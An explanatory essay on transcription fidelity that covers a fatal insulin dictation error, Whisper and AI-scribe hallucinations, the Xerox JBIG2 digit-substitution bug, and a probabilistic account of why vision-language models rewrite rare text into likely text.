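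*Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013) describes the case of Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes. In 2008 Thomas Hospital in Alabama discharged her after treating a clogged dialysis port. She soon developed complications, and her doctor sent her to a rehabilitation facility. The doctor dictated a discharge summary, and the hospital's US transcription vendor passed the dictation to subcontractors in India. The doctor had prescribed 8 units of the insulin Levemir, but the transcribers typed 80, and nobody queried it.

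A nurse then needed the medication list, but the records department had the original forms for scanning. The nurse took the dose from the typed summary, which the doctor hadn't reviewed or signed, and wrote it on an admission order that already had the doctor's signature. The rehabilitation facility gave Juno 80 units. Her heart and breathing stopped. Staff resuscitated her, but she never regained consciousness and died eight days later.

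A jury awarded her family $140 million, twice what their lawyer had suggested. AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reported that the hospital expressed condolences, called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal. According to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, the hospital, the vendor and one of the subcontractors later settled confidentially, so the family may well have received a different sum. That article relies heavily on the family's lawyer, who said the transcriptionist had misheard the dose and the summary contained two other critical errors. All the defendants had denied liability at trial. None of these accounts prints the dictation, but they all report a tenfold overdose.

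The typist misheard the dose and typed 80, and everyone after that copied faithfully. The nurse reproduced the summary, and the facility followed the order. Faithful copying protects a patient only if the text is the doctor's, and here the signature made the typist's mistake look like the doctor's instruction. If the nurse had copied from the original form, or the doctor had read the summary before anyone used it, Juno would probably have received 8 units.

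A plausibility check might have helped too. Rubin and colleagues point out that neither the nurse nor anyone at the facility questioned the dose, and that a quick look at a reference would have shown it to be fairly large. The right response was to call and confirm the dose, because some patients with severe insulin resistance do take 80 units, and software that silently changed every such dose to 8 would harm them.

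### Speech software that fills silences

Speech recognition programs don't send queries unless they are built to, and some write text where a transcriptionist would leave a blank. The best-known example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Like a VLM, it generates text piece by piece, but from sound instead of an image. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings in the spring of 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it.

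To find invented text, the researchers ran the same recordings through Whisper twice, looked for passages that differed between the runs, and checked them by hand. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter" both times, then added text about mixing softened butter in a bowl in the first run and about dipping sticks in egg wash in the second. The researchers found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true rate may have been higher, because this method would miss any invention that Whisper repeated word for word.

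Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the software's inventions harmful. Some added violence to an innocent story, others made up names or illnesses, and one added "thanks for watching" to the end of a transcript of someone retelling Cinderella. Inventions were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech, which are typical of aphasia, so patients who pause to search for a word are more likely to have words they never said added to their transcripts.

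Those tests are more than three years old, but the behaviour has continued. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote something for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The output included subtitle phrases, notes of applause and animal noises. Word error rate, the usual measure, can't score this mistake, because the correct transcript is empty and the calculation would divide by zero. The 40.3% is not a rate for ordinary consultations, in which people talk most of the time.

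Whisper's errors can spread to speech models trained on its transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained models such as Distil-Whisper this way. If the transcripts contain invented sentences, the new model learns from them as though someone had spoken them.

### Software that writes the doctor's note

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates transcribing the conversation from writing the note. Transcription requires fidelity to what people said, while writing the note requires judgement about what to keep. A good note can leave out the patient's holiday, so counting missing words is not a valid way to score it, but it should never include a drug that nobody mentioned.

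The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how a provincial agency approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor produced notes from the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. Twelve of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, including a referral for therapy and a finding of "no masses" that nobody had discussed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

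The agency approved all 20 systems despite their errors. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, against 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a system could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister replied that the errors happened in testing, not in appointments. That's true, but the tests were meant to predict how the systems would perform in appointments. There are two better reasons to be cautious about the figures. They count systems that erred at least once, not the rate of errors per consultation, and the tools have since changed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to versions in use through the summer of 2025.

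The best evidence here on error rates comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study at a California hospital system. Doctors rated 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own appointments in July and August 2024. They found invented content in 11.5% of the notes and omissions in 18%. Most errors were minor, but 5.3% of the notes contained one that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The scribe wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes in one draft, and in another it instructed a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. The doctors had volunteered for the trial and were judging from memory, usually within a few hours, so they may have missed some errors.

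Doctors are supposed to catch such errors when they review the draft. The vendor had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had changed nothing in 143 of them. Many of those 143 may have needed no changes. If serious errors were as common among them as in the rated sample, about eight would have entered patients' records with a serious error. The real number should be lower if doctors read the drafts before accepting them, but the editing data can't show whether they did. In Ontario, the scribes were not required to make doctors confirm that they had read the note, and the Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding this requirement.

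Whether a doctor catches an error depends partly on how absurd it looks. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Such errors are easy to notice. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could also see video got only 46 of 2,160 items wrong, but it recorded a 145 mg strength as 160 mg and a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A busy doctor could easily miss either error and sign the record.

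AI scribes can also correct a human mistake that should appear in the record. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), medical students acted out consultations between an English-speaking doctor and Spanish-speaking patients, with an interpreter who made 20 scripted errors. Two commercial scribes, tested in August 2025, carried 11 and 12 of the errors into their notes. The notes nearly always repeated the interpreter's mistranslations of the patient, but when the interpreter mistranslated the doctor, they usually gave the doctor's original words and so didn't show what the patient had heard.

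In one scene the doctor said to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes' notes said every six. That matches the doctor's advice, but each tablet contains 500 mg of acetaminophen, so the patient was told to take up to 6,000 mg a day instead of 4,000, the usual adult maximum. If the patient came back ill, the next doctor would read the note and see a safe dose. The scribes had recorded audio of both versions, and a note giving both would have shown that someone needed to ring the patient. Rabotin and colleagues counted this case as an error that the scribes didn't propagate, but acknowledged that it strained their definition. The study covered only 20 scripted errors and two products, so it can't show how often this happens.

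### Levothyroxine 100 mg

Suppose a clinic scans a paper prescription and a model transcribes it for the pharmacy. The prescription reads "levothyroxine 100 mg". Levothyroxine replaces a missing thyroid hormone, and adults commonly take between 25 and 200 micrograms a day. The doctor surely meant 100 micrograms, because a dose of 100 milligrams would take a thousand 100-microgram tablets.

| Policy | Text that reaches the pharmacist | Who loses the chance to catch the error |
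|---|---|---|
| Copying | levothyroxine 100 mg | Nobody, but the pharmacist has to notice it unaided |
| Silent correction | levothyroxine 100 micrograms | The pharmacist, the doctor and the patient |
| Copying with a query | levothyroxine 100 mg [micrograms? Confirm with prescriber] | Nobody, as long as someone answers the query |

Copying the error is safer here than it looks, because the dose is so obviously wrong that a pharmacist who reads "100 mg" will almost certainly call the doctor. The danger is greater when the text goes to another program first. A stock system that reads the drug and the number but ignores the unit would match "levothyroxine 100" to the 100-microgram tablets, so the error would still be corrected without anyone noticing.

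Silent correction would usually give this patient the right medicine, and sooner. It would also remove the pharmacist's reason to call, so the doctor wouldn't find out about the error. That matters if the error came from a faulty template that prints "mg" on every thyroid prescription. The patient might have noticed that an uncorrected label differed from the one on the last box, but the corrected label would give them no reason to ask about it.

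The unit is very probably the mistake, but the drug name could be wrong instead. Losartan, a blood pressure drug, comes in 100 mg tablets, and a doctor who picked the wrong name from an alphabetical menu could have produced exactly this line. Changing the unit would then turn an impossible prescription into an ordinary one for a medicine the patient doesn't need, and remove the only visible sign of the mistake. The expected-cost rule also favours a query, because a wrong correction could do serious harm and a phone call takes little time.

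The query also covers the possibility that the paper was right and the model misread it, since a handwritten "µg", the symbol for micrograms, looks a lot like "mg". The pharmacist can check the scan if the pharmacy received it. If the paper does say "mg", the doctor writes a new prescription for what the patient was supposed to have, and the transcript of the old one still says 100 mg.

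## Scanning without altering the page: the Xerox case

A pharmacist who doubts a transcript can check it against the scan, as long as the scan shows what is on the paper. For about eight years, some Xerox office machines could replace digits in a scan with other digits from the same page, and the results looked like ordinary clean scans. The machines made these changes before any OCR program received the image, so even a perfect reading system would have copied the wrong number.

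### A room that shrank

On 24 July 2013 someone scanned a building plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and printed the scan. Each room on the plan had its area in a small box. David Kriesel, the German computer scientist who made the fault public, writes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the printout gave one room about 22 square metres and the much larger room beside it 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* gives the larger room's figure as 21.11 on the original and 14.13 on the copy. The wrong number was crisp and fitted neatly in its box, and people noticed it only because the larger room was labelled with the smaller area.

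Kriesel scanned the plan again with OCR switched off. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while the 7556 made different ones in each of three runs.

Kriesel's next example was a cost table that the 7535 had scanned some weeks earlier. The machine had changed a 65 to an 85, which stood out because the costs in such tables normally rise from line to line. After he published the scan, readers told him that a 60 elsewhere on it had become an 80, which he had missed even though he was looking for wrong digits.

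He then made a test page of numbers in 7-point Arial, with digits less than 2 mm tall. He scanned it, used OCR to compare the scan with the original, and checked the differences by hand because OCR also makes mistakes. Many sixes had turned into eights. The false eights had a small dent on the left side, which an 8 has in Arial and a 6 doesn't. The machine had therefore pasted in a complete picture of an 8 rather than smudged a 6 until it looked like one.

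### Xerox changes its account

Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July. The support staff had never heard of it, though some reproduced it on their own machines. After a week without a solution, he published his findings. Readers in several countries soon reproduced the fault too, and some suggested that the cause was JBIG2, a format for compressing black-and-white images.

Xerox's engineers already knew this could happen. The machines had three quality settings, and the lowest, called "normal", made the smallest files. A notice beside that setting in the administrator's web page warned that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". On 6 August Tse, a principal engineer at Xerox, described the errors as an inherent trade-off of JBIG2 at low quality and resolution, and advised customers to use the factory default, "higher". Kriesel spoke to him and to Rick Dastin,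 a Xerox vice president, the same day. Kriesel writes in *Conference call with Xerox* that they agreed the names of the settings might mislead people. Somebody who sees "normal" will reasonably assume it is good enough for normal work.

Until then, the problem seemed to be a badly labelled option. On 7 August, Dastin promised customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would not see substitutions at the factory settings. The next day, a commenter replied that they had found substitutions on two models at those settings, and less often at "highest". Xerox staff looked at the commenter's images and said they were confident that the images showed something other than substitutions.

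Kriesel then found altered numbers at the "higher" setting on a WorkCentre 7545, scanning at 300 dots per inch (dpi) instead of the default 200. On 11 August he tried the remaining setting, "highest". He reports in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* that the files were 21, 34 and 67 KB for "normal", "higher" and "highest". The settings did change the compression, but all three files contained wrong numbers. A customer who had followed Xerox's advice would have had a larger file that could still contain wrong digits.

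That evening Dastin acknowledged a software bug and apologized. In *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, Kriesel was relieved that he wouldn't go down in history as "the guy too dumb to read the manual". Xerox still maintained that the problem concerned "stress documents", which have small type, stray specks or poor legibility, or have been scanned several times. It had earlier said that substitution couldn't happen at the default settings, but in a question-and-answer sheet of 13 August, Xerox (2013) said only that it was "unlikely" with normal office documents.

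That may well be true of a business letter in 11-point type. But Kriesel's digits were perfectly readable on paper, and many important documents have small digits, including floor plans, price lists and laboratory reports. The fault was common on such pages. Kriesel wrote that in all his tests, scanning a single page was enough to produce wrong digits. Xerox did not publish how many customers' scans were wrong, and it probably had no way of finding out.

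Kriesel, in *Xerox patch pretested*, found that the new software simply removed pattern matching, the step that reused pictures of characters, from every setting. Files grew slightly, but he could find no altered numbers on test pages where he had previously spotted them within seconds. Xerox began releasing the patch on 22 August, but machine owners had to install it. Hundreds of thousands of machines may have needed it, and Xerox had no complete list of customers because it sold through a decentralized network. In January 2014 a Xerox employee described the issue as resolved, while Kriesel suspected at about the same time that hundreds of thousands of machines were still running the old software, but neither gave a count.

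The patch also did not correct existing scans. One commenter on Xerox's blog, who looked after about 500 Xerox copiers for a Canadian city, said the office approving building designs used them to keep its records. Companies that asked Kriesel for help wanted to correct their old files, avoid publicity and stay eligible for compensation. These aims conflict, because a company that replaces its faulty scans may destroy its evidence against the manufacturer.

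### How JBIG2 stores a page

JBIG2 is an international standard, first published in 2000, for images in which every pixel is either black or white. A page of text contains the same few dozen shapes hundreds of times, so the compression program, or encoder, can save space by storing each shape once. It works roughly like this:

1. Cut the page into patches of black pixels, usually one for each character. The standard calls these patches symbols.
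2. Compare each symbol with the shapes already in a dictionary for the document.
3. If one of them is similar enough, store only its number in the dictionary and the symbol's position on the page.
4. If none is, add the new shape to the dictionary and store its position.

When a program opens the file, it pastes the dictionary shapes back at the stored positions. This method is called pattern matching and substitution. Every 6 on the page becomes a copy of one representative 6, but if the encoder matches too loosely, some sixes become copies of an 8.

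In a related method, soft pattern matching, the encoder also stores the pixels where each character differs from its dictionary shape, and the program that opens the file puts them back. If the encoder stores every difference, the result is identical to the original scan, so a bad match makes the file slightly larger but can't change a digit. Good matches differ in few pixels, so their corrections take little space.

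Kriesel thinks Xerox's software left this step out, though he couldn't see its source code. He doesn't blame JBIG2, because the standard specifies how to unpack a file but lets the encoder's maker decide how strictly to match. The 2018 edition, ISO/IEC's *Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images*, still covers both lossy compression, which discards information, and lossless compression, which keeps all of it.

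A symbol can contain more than one character. Confusing similar digits is unlikely to have turned 21.11 into 14.13, since the machine would have had to match a 2 with a 1 and a 1 with a 4. More likely, it treated the whole number as one patch and reused another room's label. Kriesel suggested that Xerox reduce the maximum patch size.

### A 6 and an 8 in 35 dots

A simple font, like those on old electronic displays, draws each digit on a grid 5 dots wide and 7 high. Here are a 6 and an 8, with the dots in which they differ:

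```
   6         8       differ
 .###.     .###.     .....
 #....     #...#     ....#
 #....     #...#     ....#
 ####.     .###.     #....
 #...#     #...#     .....
 #...#     #...#     .....
 .###.     .###.     .....
```

The 6 and the 8 differ in 3 of 35 pixels, or 8.6%. An encoder that treats two shapes as the same if they differ in no more than 10% of their pixels would merge them. With a tolerance of 5%, it would keep them separate.

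Whichever of 6 or 8 comes first on the page goes into the dictionary and replaces later instances of the other. ITPro reported changes in both directions.

The stricter tolerance makes files larger because real scans are noisy. Two sixes printed by the same machine may differ by a couple of pixels because of dust, uneven ink or the way the edges fall on the scanner's grid. Two pixels out of 35 is 5.7%, so an encoder with a 5% tolerance would store both sixes separately. A manufacturer that advertises small files therefore has a reason to loosen the tolerance.

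Noise can also make different digits more alike. If spread ink fills the two open dots on the right side of the 6, the digit differs from the 8 by only one dot, or 2.9%, and the encoder merges them even at the stricter tolerance. Tightening the tolerance makes substitutions rarer but can't rule them out. Dastin reported a similar result for the "higher" and "highest" settings, although he attributed the remaining errors to a bug and gave no tolerance.

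Higher resolution makes accidental matches less likely, because specks and rough edges take up a smaller share of each character, but a 6 remains just as similar in shape to an 8. Doubling the resolution turns every dot into four pixels, so the two digits differ in 12 pixels out of 140, which is still 8.6%. This fits the errors Kriesel found at 300 dpi.

### Why nobody can undo the change

Most compression damage is visible. An over-compressed photograph turns blocky, and a reader who sees a blurred digit knows to be careful with it. But JBIG2's substitutes look sharp because each one is a real scan of a character in the same typeface, taken from the same page.

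Substitution leaves one visible trace. Xerox's staff explained that substituted characters are identical down to the pixel, whereas two eights from an ordinary scan nearly always differ slightly. Kriesel saw those small differences return after he installed the patch. Someone who zooms in on an old file and finds dozens of identical eights can conclude that the encoder reused one shape. But most of those eights are probably correct, and the file doesn't show which ones were sixes on the original page.

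Suppose a page has 40 eights, and the encoder has also matched 3 sixes to the same shape. The file then holds 43 references to one dictionary entry. The pixels that distinguished the sixes are not in the file, so neither a better OCR program nor a careful reader can recover them. Context may raise suspicion, as it did with the room areas, but only the paper or an independent scan can show which digits were printed. Kriesel suggested to Tse that if he disputed a digit in such a file, nobody could use the file to prove him wrong. Kriesel recalls that Tse agreed and called it a "probabilistic" matter.

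Kriesel concludes from this that the reused parts of such scans have no legal value, even where no error occurred. He calls his own legal assessment amateurish, and the conclusion is probably too broad, since US federal courts usually accept an accurate copy. But an opponent who learns that the scan came from an unpatched WorkCentre has a good reason to question its accuracy and ask for the paper original. A company that has shredded the original may be unable to show that the scan is accurate.

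### What archives and agencies now require

The strictest rules apply to "replacement scanning", in which an organization scans its paper and then destroys the originals. German law allows federal authorities to replace paper if the scan matches it in both image and content. According to the German Federal Archives, following the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) guideline on the practice, TR-03138, can count as meeting the law's technical standard.

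Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, reports that BSI's ban took effect on 16 March 2015 and named two methods, soft pattern matching and pattern matching and substitution. In version 1.1 of the guideline, from 2017, BSI replaced these names with a single ban on "symbol coding". BSI accepts other compression in principle, including lossy kinds. BSI published the current version, 1.5, in December 2024, and a contract should cite that version.

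Some software makers think the ban goes too far. PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?* argues that lossless JBIG2 can't cause the fault. This is correct, because the stored differences restore every pixel. BSI answers that even correctly built symbol coding doesn't give legal certainty, since nobody can reliably establish that the scan and the paper agree. That is a weak argument against a lossless file, which reproduces the scan exactly. A better, practical argument for the ban is that buyers usually can't inspect the encoder and have to trust the manufacturer's claim that it is lossless. Xerox had wrongly assured its customers that the "higher" setting was safe.

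KOST, the Swiss coordination office for the long-term archiving of electronic records, advises against any kind of JBIG2. The US National Archives, in its tables of acceptable formats for agencies, rejects digitized records in PDFs saved with lossy compression, such as JPEG and JBIG2. BSI, by contrast, tolerates ordinary JPEG. Its rule addresses the more dangerous fault, since readers can see that a digit is blurred but not that it has been substituted. But a reading model may guess at a blurred digit with no sign that it is guessing, which is a reason to prefer the American rule when software will read the scans.

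### Choosing capture settings

Avoiding symbol coding takes more storage. The committee behind JBIG2 says its lossless mode typically makes files three to five times smaller than CCITT Group 4, an older lossless method that fax machines use. But black-and-white pages are small. A million of them at 100 KB each come to 100 GB, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

For an office that is setting up a scanner, the following steps should be enough in most cases:

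1. Find the smallest characters that matter, such as decimal points or the figures on a plan, and choose the resolution for those. A digit in 7-point Arial is about 14 pixels tall at 200 dpi, 21 at 300 dpi and 42 at 600 dpi. Bundesnotarkammer's *Checkliste_Beratung durch Systembetreuer* (2021), a checklist for German notaries, specifies colour at 300 dpi, and 600 dpi for floor plans and site plans unless 300 is clearly enough.
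2. Ask the supplier to name the compression method in writing, because a label such as "normal" or "high quality" doesn't identify one. Choose a lossless method, and make sure that symbol coding is absent or switched off. It isn't enough to ask for PDF/A, the archival version of PDF, because PDF/A permits JBIG2.
3. Turn off speck removal and other automatic clean-up unless the page is hard to read without it. BSI allows such processing only to improve legibility, and requires a record of it.
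4. Print a page of random digits in the smallest type the office uses, scan it several times, and compare every digit with the list that produced it. One scan isn't enough, since the 7556 made different errors in each run. Then zoom in on some of the eights. If they match in every pixel, the encoder is probably reusing shapes.
5. Save the settings as a named profile, and have a second person check any change to it. On the Xerox machines, anyone at the front panel could change the settings for a single job. Repeat the test after every repair or software update.
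6. Compare a sample of real scans with the paper before anyone destroys the paper. BSI forbids destroying originals before this check is complete.

The test page matters most, because it would have exposed the fault on an affected machine whatever the manual said. An office with an archive of old scans can run the same test on the machine that made them, if it still has the machine and hasn't updated the software. Any errors would show which paper originals to look for first, though a clean result wouldn't prove that the old scans are accurate.

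### How far the comparison with language models goes

People who write about VLMs that alter text often bring up the Xerox case, and in some ways the comparison is fair. In both cases the software swaps one clean, believable character for another and leaves no mark. Xerox also put its warning where few users would look. Kriesel proposed that if Xerox kept the compression, it should make users dismiss a warning every time they scanned in the risky mode, and watermark every resulting file so that later readers would know the mode had been used. Both measures would suit a reading model too.

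The causes are different, however. The scanner compared only shapes, so it turned a 6 into an 8 because the two looked alike, whether or not an 8 made sense there. Its errors tended to make a document less consistent, which is how people found the fault: the 85 broke the order of the cost table, and the 14 was too small for its room. A VLM also takes into account which text is likely, so its errors tend to make a document more consistent. A check that adds up an invoice may therefore catch a scanner's substitution but not a model's repair.

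The scanner would also have left "Recieved" unchanged, as long as it matched each letter correctly, because it didn't work with words. Its fault was easier to remove than a VLM's, because Xerox could delete pattern matching and accept slightly larger files. A VLM uses its knowledge of language to read difficult text, so its developers can't simply remove it.

A VLM normally leaves the scan intact, so anyone who doubts the transcript can check it against the scan. Xerox's fault damaged the scan itself, which makes this check unreliable. Suppose a VLM reads the scanned cost table and writes 65 where the scan shows 85, because 65 fits the table's order. The transcript now matches the original paper document, but a checker who has only the scan will mark the 65 as an error and change it to 85.

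## Why reading models replace rare text with likely text

A VLM reads each word using both its shape on the page and the text around it. The two usually agree, but they conflict when the page contains something rare, such as a typo, an unusual surname or a wrong total. The model can then write the likelier text even though the print is legible, such as 65 for a clear 85.

### One token at a time

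A VLM writes in tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole common word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the transcript and repeats the calculation. These probabilities depend on the image as well as the text, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, explains:

P(next token | image, prompt, text so far)

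Suppose a school register contains the name "Michaella", and the model has written "Micha" so far. The letters in the image support "ella" as the continuation, but "ela" is more likely based on the text alone because "Michaela" is the more common spelling. The model gives each continuation a single probability, which doesn't show how much the image contributed.

One way to estimate a model's language prior is to run the model without the image. *BTS* (2026), a paper on VLMs that rely too heavily on text, removes the visual tokens, keeps the prompt and the text so far, and uses the resulting probabilities as the estimate. This estimate may be inaccurate, because a model might behave oddly when it has to transcribe a page without the image.

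The prior changes with every word. After "peanut", a model can predict "butter" without looking at the image, an example from *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024). That paper also found that the image had less influence on the next token as a model wrote more. However, it studied open-ended writing, and a transcriber needs new information from the image on every line. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) found that how much a model relies on the image depends on both its position in the text and whether it has already written down the information it needs. A transcription therefore won't necessarily be less faithful at the end of a page than at the beginning, but it might be less faithful where a name repeats. Once the model has written "Michaela" in one row of the register, it is probably more likely to write that spelling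 in the next.

Token size may matter too. A common word often has its own token, while a misspelling takes several shorter ones. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared models that write one byte at a time with models that use multi-letter tokens. The byte models did consistently better on two tests of reading text in images, though neither test measures how many typos the models keep.

### What a copyist wants and what a corrector wants

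To separate copying from correcting, let x be the image, g the string printed on the page, and w the string the writer intended. In the hinge invoice, g is "Recieved" and w is "Received".

A copyist wants the most probable g given x. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | x) ∝ P(x | g) P(g)

The first factor, P(x | g), is the probability of getting this image if the text on the page is g. The second, P(g), is the probability of g on such a page before seeing the image. Even a strict copyist needs the second factor, because a smudge may fit several words equally well.

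A corrector wants the most probable w given x:

P(w | x) = Σ P(w | g) P(g | x), summed over every possible g

Here P(w | g) is the probability that the writer meant w, given that the printed word is g. The formula assumes that once the printed word is known, the image gives no further information about the intended word.

Both halves of this calculation are older than VLMs. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, described a program that treated a typo as an intended word with noise added during typing. Kopec and Chou, in *Document Image Decoding Using Markov Source Models*, applied the same idea to the step from text to image, treating reading a page as decoding a message from a noisy channel. Kolak, Byrne and Resnik, in *A Generative Probabilistic OCR Model for NLP Applications*, modelled the whole process from true text to noisy OCR output. An engineer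 who builds a system from such parts can leave out P(w | g) to get one that copies the page as written. A VLM has no separate part to remove, so whether the string it produces is closer to g or to w depends on its training and on the request.

### Michaella or Michaela

Suppose the name in a register is "Michaella", and the only other candidate is "Michaela". The slightly blurred image is 50 times as probable if the name is "Michaella" as if it is "Michaela", but the prior probability of "Michaela" is 200 times that of "Michaella". Together, these give odds of 200 to 50, or 4 to 1, for "Michaela". Its probability is therefore 0.8, even though the image supports "Michaella".

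The next two rows of this table change one number each. All the numbers are invented.

| Image favours "Michaella" by | Prior favours "Michaela" by | Probability of "Michaella" | Probability of "Michaela" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 200 to 1 | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| 1,000 to 1 | 200 to 1 | **0.83** | 0.17 |
| 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 | **0.71** | 0.29 |

With a clearer image, the model outputs the printed form. It also does so with the original image if the prior gives unusual names more probability, as a prior for a school register probably should. An unclear image and a strong prior both make substitution more likely, and the model outputs the printed form only when the image favors it by a larger ratio than the prior favors the substitute.

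Developers often set transcription models to pick the most probable token every time. If "Michaela" has a probability of 0.8, such a model would write it on every run, not on four runs out of five. Getting the same answer twice is then no evidence that the answer is right.

The inference in the first row is also reasonable. If the prior is accurate for these registers, "Michaela" is the best guess from that image and will be right four times in five. But almost all the errors will affect people with unusual names. And if the prior comes from published books, it will underestimate how often hurried clerks misspell words, so the model will replace more misspellings than even a model with an accurate prior would.

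So far this is the copyist's calculation. Now suppose that seven in ten of the Michaellas in such registers are slips for "Michaela", and that nobody makes the opposite slip. With the clearer image, the probability that the girl's name is "Michaela" is

0.7 × 0.83 + 1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.75

Given the same image and the same prior, a copyist should write "Michaella" and a corrector should write "Michaela". A perfect image would raise the copyist's confidence in "Michaella" to 1, but the corrector would still prefer "Michaela", with probability 0.7. Rescanning at a higher resolution can therefore help a system that misreads weak images, but it won't stop a system from reading the letters correctly and then writing what the clerk probably meant.

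Real substitutions resemble the invented one. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) describes a language model that changed the surname "Elryngton" to "Baryngton" while expanding the abbreviations in a transcribed Latin court record. Both look like English surnames, so a reader without the manuscript has no reason to doubt "Baryngton". *ExpertHTR* (2026), a study of handwriting recognition, found that its baseline model replaced whole words with common ones. The improved model kept closer to the shapes on the page but still failed on rare words missing from its training vocabulary, including the street name "Peupliers".

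### Blur, familiar spellings and surroundings

In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested both halves of the argument on 781 generated pictures of signs, labels and boards. Each picture contained a misspelled word in a scene that suggested the correct one, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. To ensure the letters were legible, they kept a picture only if a reader could recover the misspelling from the cropped word alone. They then asked 15 VLMs to return the text inside a red outline, and sorted the answers by whether they gave the printed spelling, the usual spelling or something else.

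On clear pictures, the models returned the usual spelling between 8% and 59% of the time, and 26% on average. When Cheng and colleagues blurred only the word, the rate rose in all 15 models, to an average of 37%. In the four models they tested with stronger blur, the rate was between 43% and 61%. The researchers did not check that the blurred words were still readable, so some of these answers may be sensible guesses at letters that had disappeared.

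To measure the strength of the prior, the researchers used a small separate language model to score how much likelier the usual spelling was than the printed one. The VLMs rewrote 20.5% of the words in the fifth of pictures where this gap was smallest, and 38.0% in the fifth where it was largest. The calculation predicts this pattern, but the result is an association, and a fairly weak one (a correlation of about 0.26). The separate model's scores are also only a proxy for the VLMs' own priors.

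In a better experiment, the researchers painted everything outside the red outline grey and left the pixels inside it unchanged. GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 29.6% to 11.0%, and the three other models they tested also improved, by 7 to 20 percentage points. Most of the rewrites that disappeared became exact copies rather than new errors, so GPT-5.2 could evidently read many of the misspellings it had replaced. In terms of the name example, the grey paint weakened the expectation without changing the image evidence for the word.

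Some models seem to correct text even after they have identified the printed letters. When a version of Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning was shown "uher", it repeated the printed string, questioned it, and then answered "usher". The version without written reasoning answered "uher". Cheng and colleagues found only seven cases in which the reasoning contained both the exact printed spelling and the exact usual spelling, and the model answered with the usual one. They caution that written reasoning doesn't reveal what causes the answer inside the model.

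These rates don't apply to ordinary documents such as invoices, because the researchers tested signs beside dolphins and designed the pictures to provoke rewriting. A capable language model also doesn't necessarily rewrite what it reads. Gemini 3 Flash returned the usual spelling for 11% of the clear signs, but Lee and colleagues found that it rewrote none of the scrambled words on their document pages.

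### DeepSeek-OCR on pages of nonsense

A model can also run short of visual evidence because its encoder compresses the page. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) presented a model designed to store long texts as images in fewer tokens. Its encoder cuts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 visual tokens. At lower resolutions it uses fewer tokens. Wei and colleagues reported that the model decoded about 97% of the text correctly when a page had up to ten text tokens for every visual token, and about 60% at twenty to one.

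How much of that performance comes from the image? Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, took the text of 112 English pages from Fox, a document-reading test, and made new images of it. They then altered the text in several ways and made images of the altered versions too. In one version, key words became absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". Other versions swapped two letters, or shuffled all the letters, in a tenth of the words. The last consisted entirely of random letters in made-up words of similar length. This table gives the model's average accuracy, which the paper calls precision, at three settings:

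| Text on the page | Tiny, 64 visual tokens | Small, 100 | Base, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd key words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The second row fits the name example well. Absurd words lowered the model's score by 11 percentage points at the Tiny setting but by less than one at Base, where the model had more visual evidence and hardly relied on the sentence making sense. Misspellings still lowered the score by about four points at Base, so expectations about spelling seem harder to overcome than expectations about meaning.

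Some of the model's errors corrected the text, such as reading "ayreadl" as "already". It also read "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", as "expected", a likely English word but neither the printed string nor the original.

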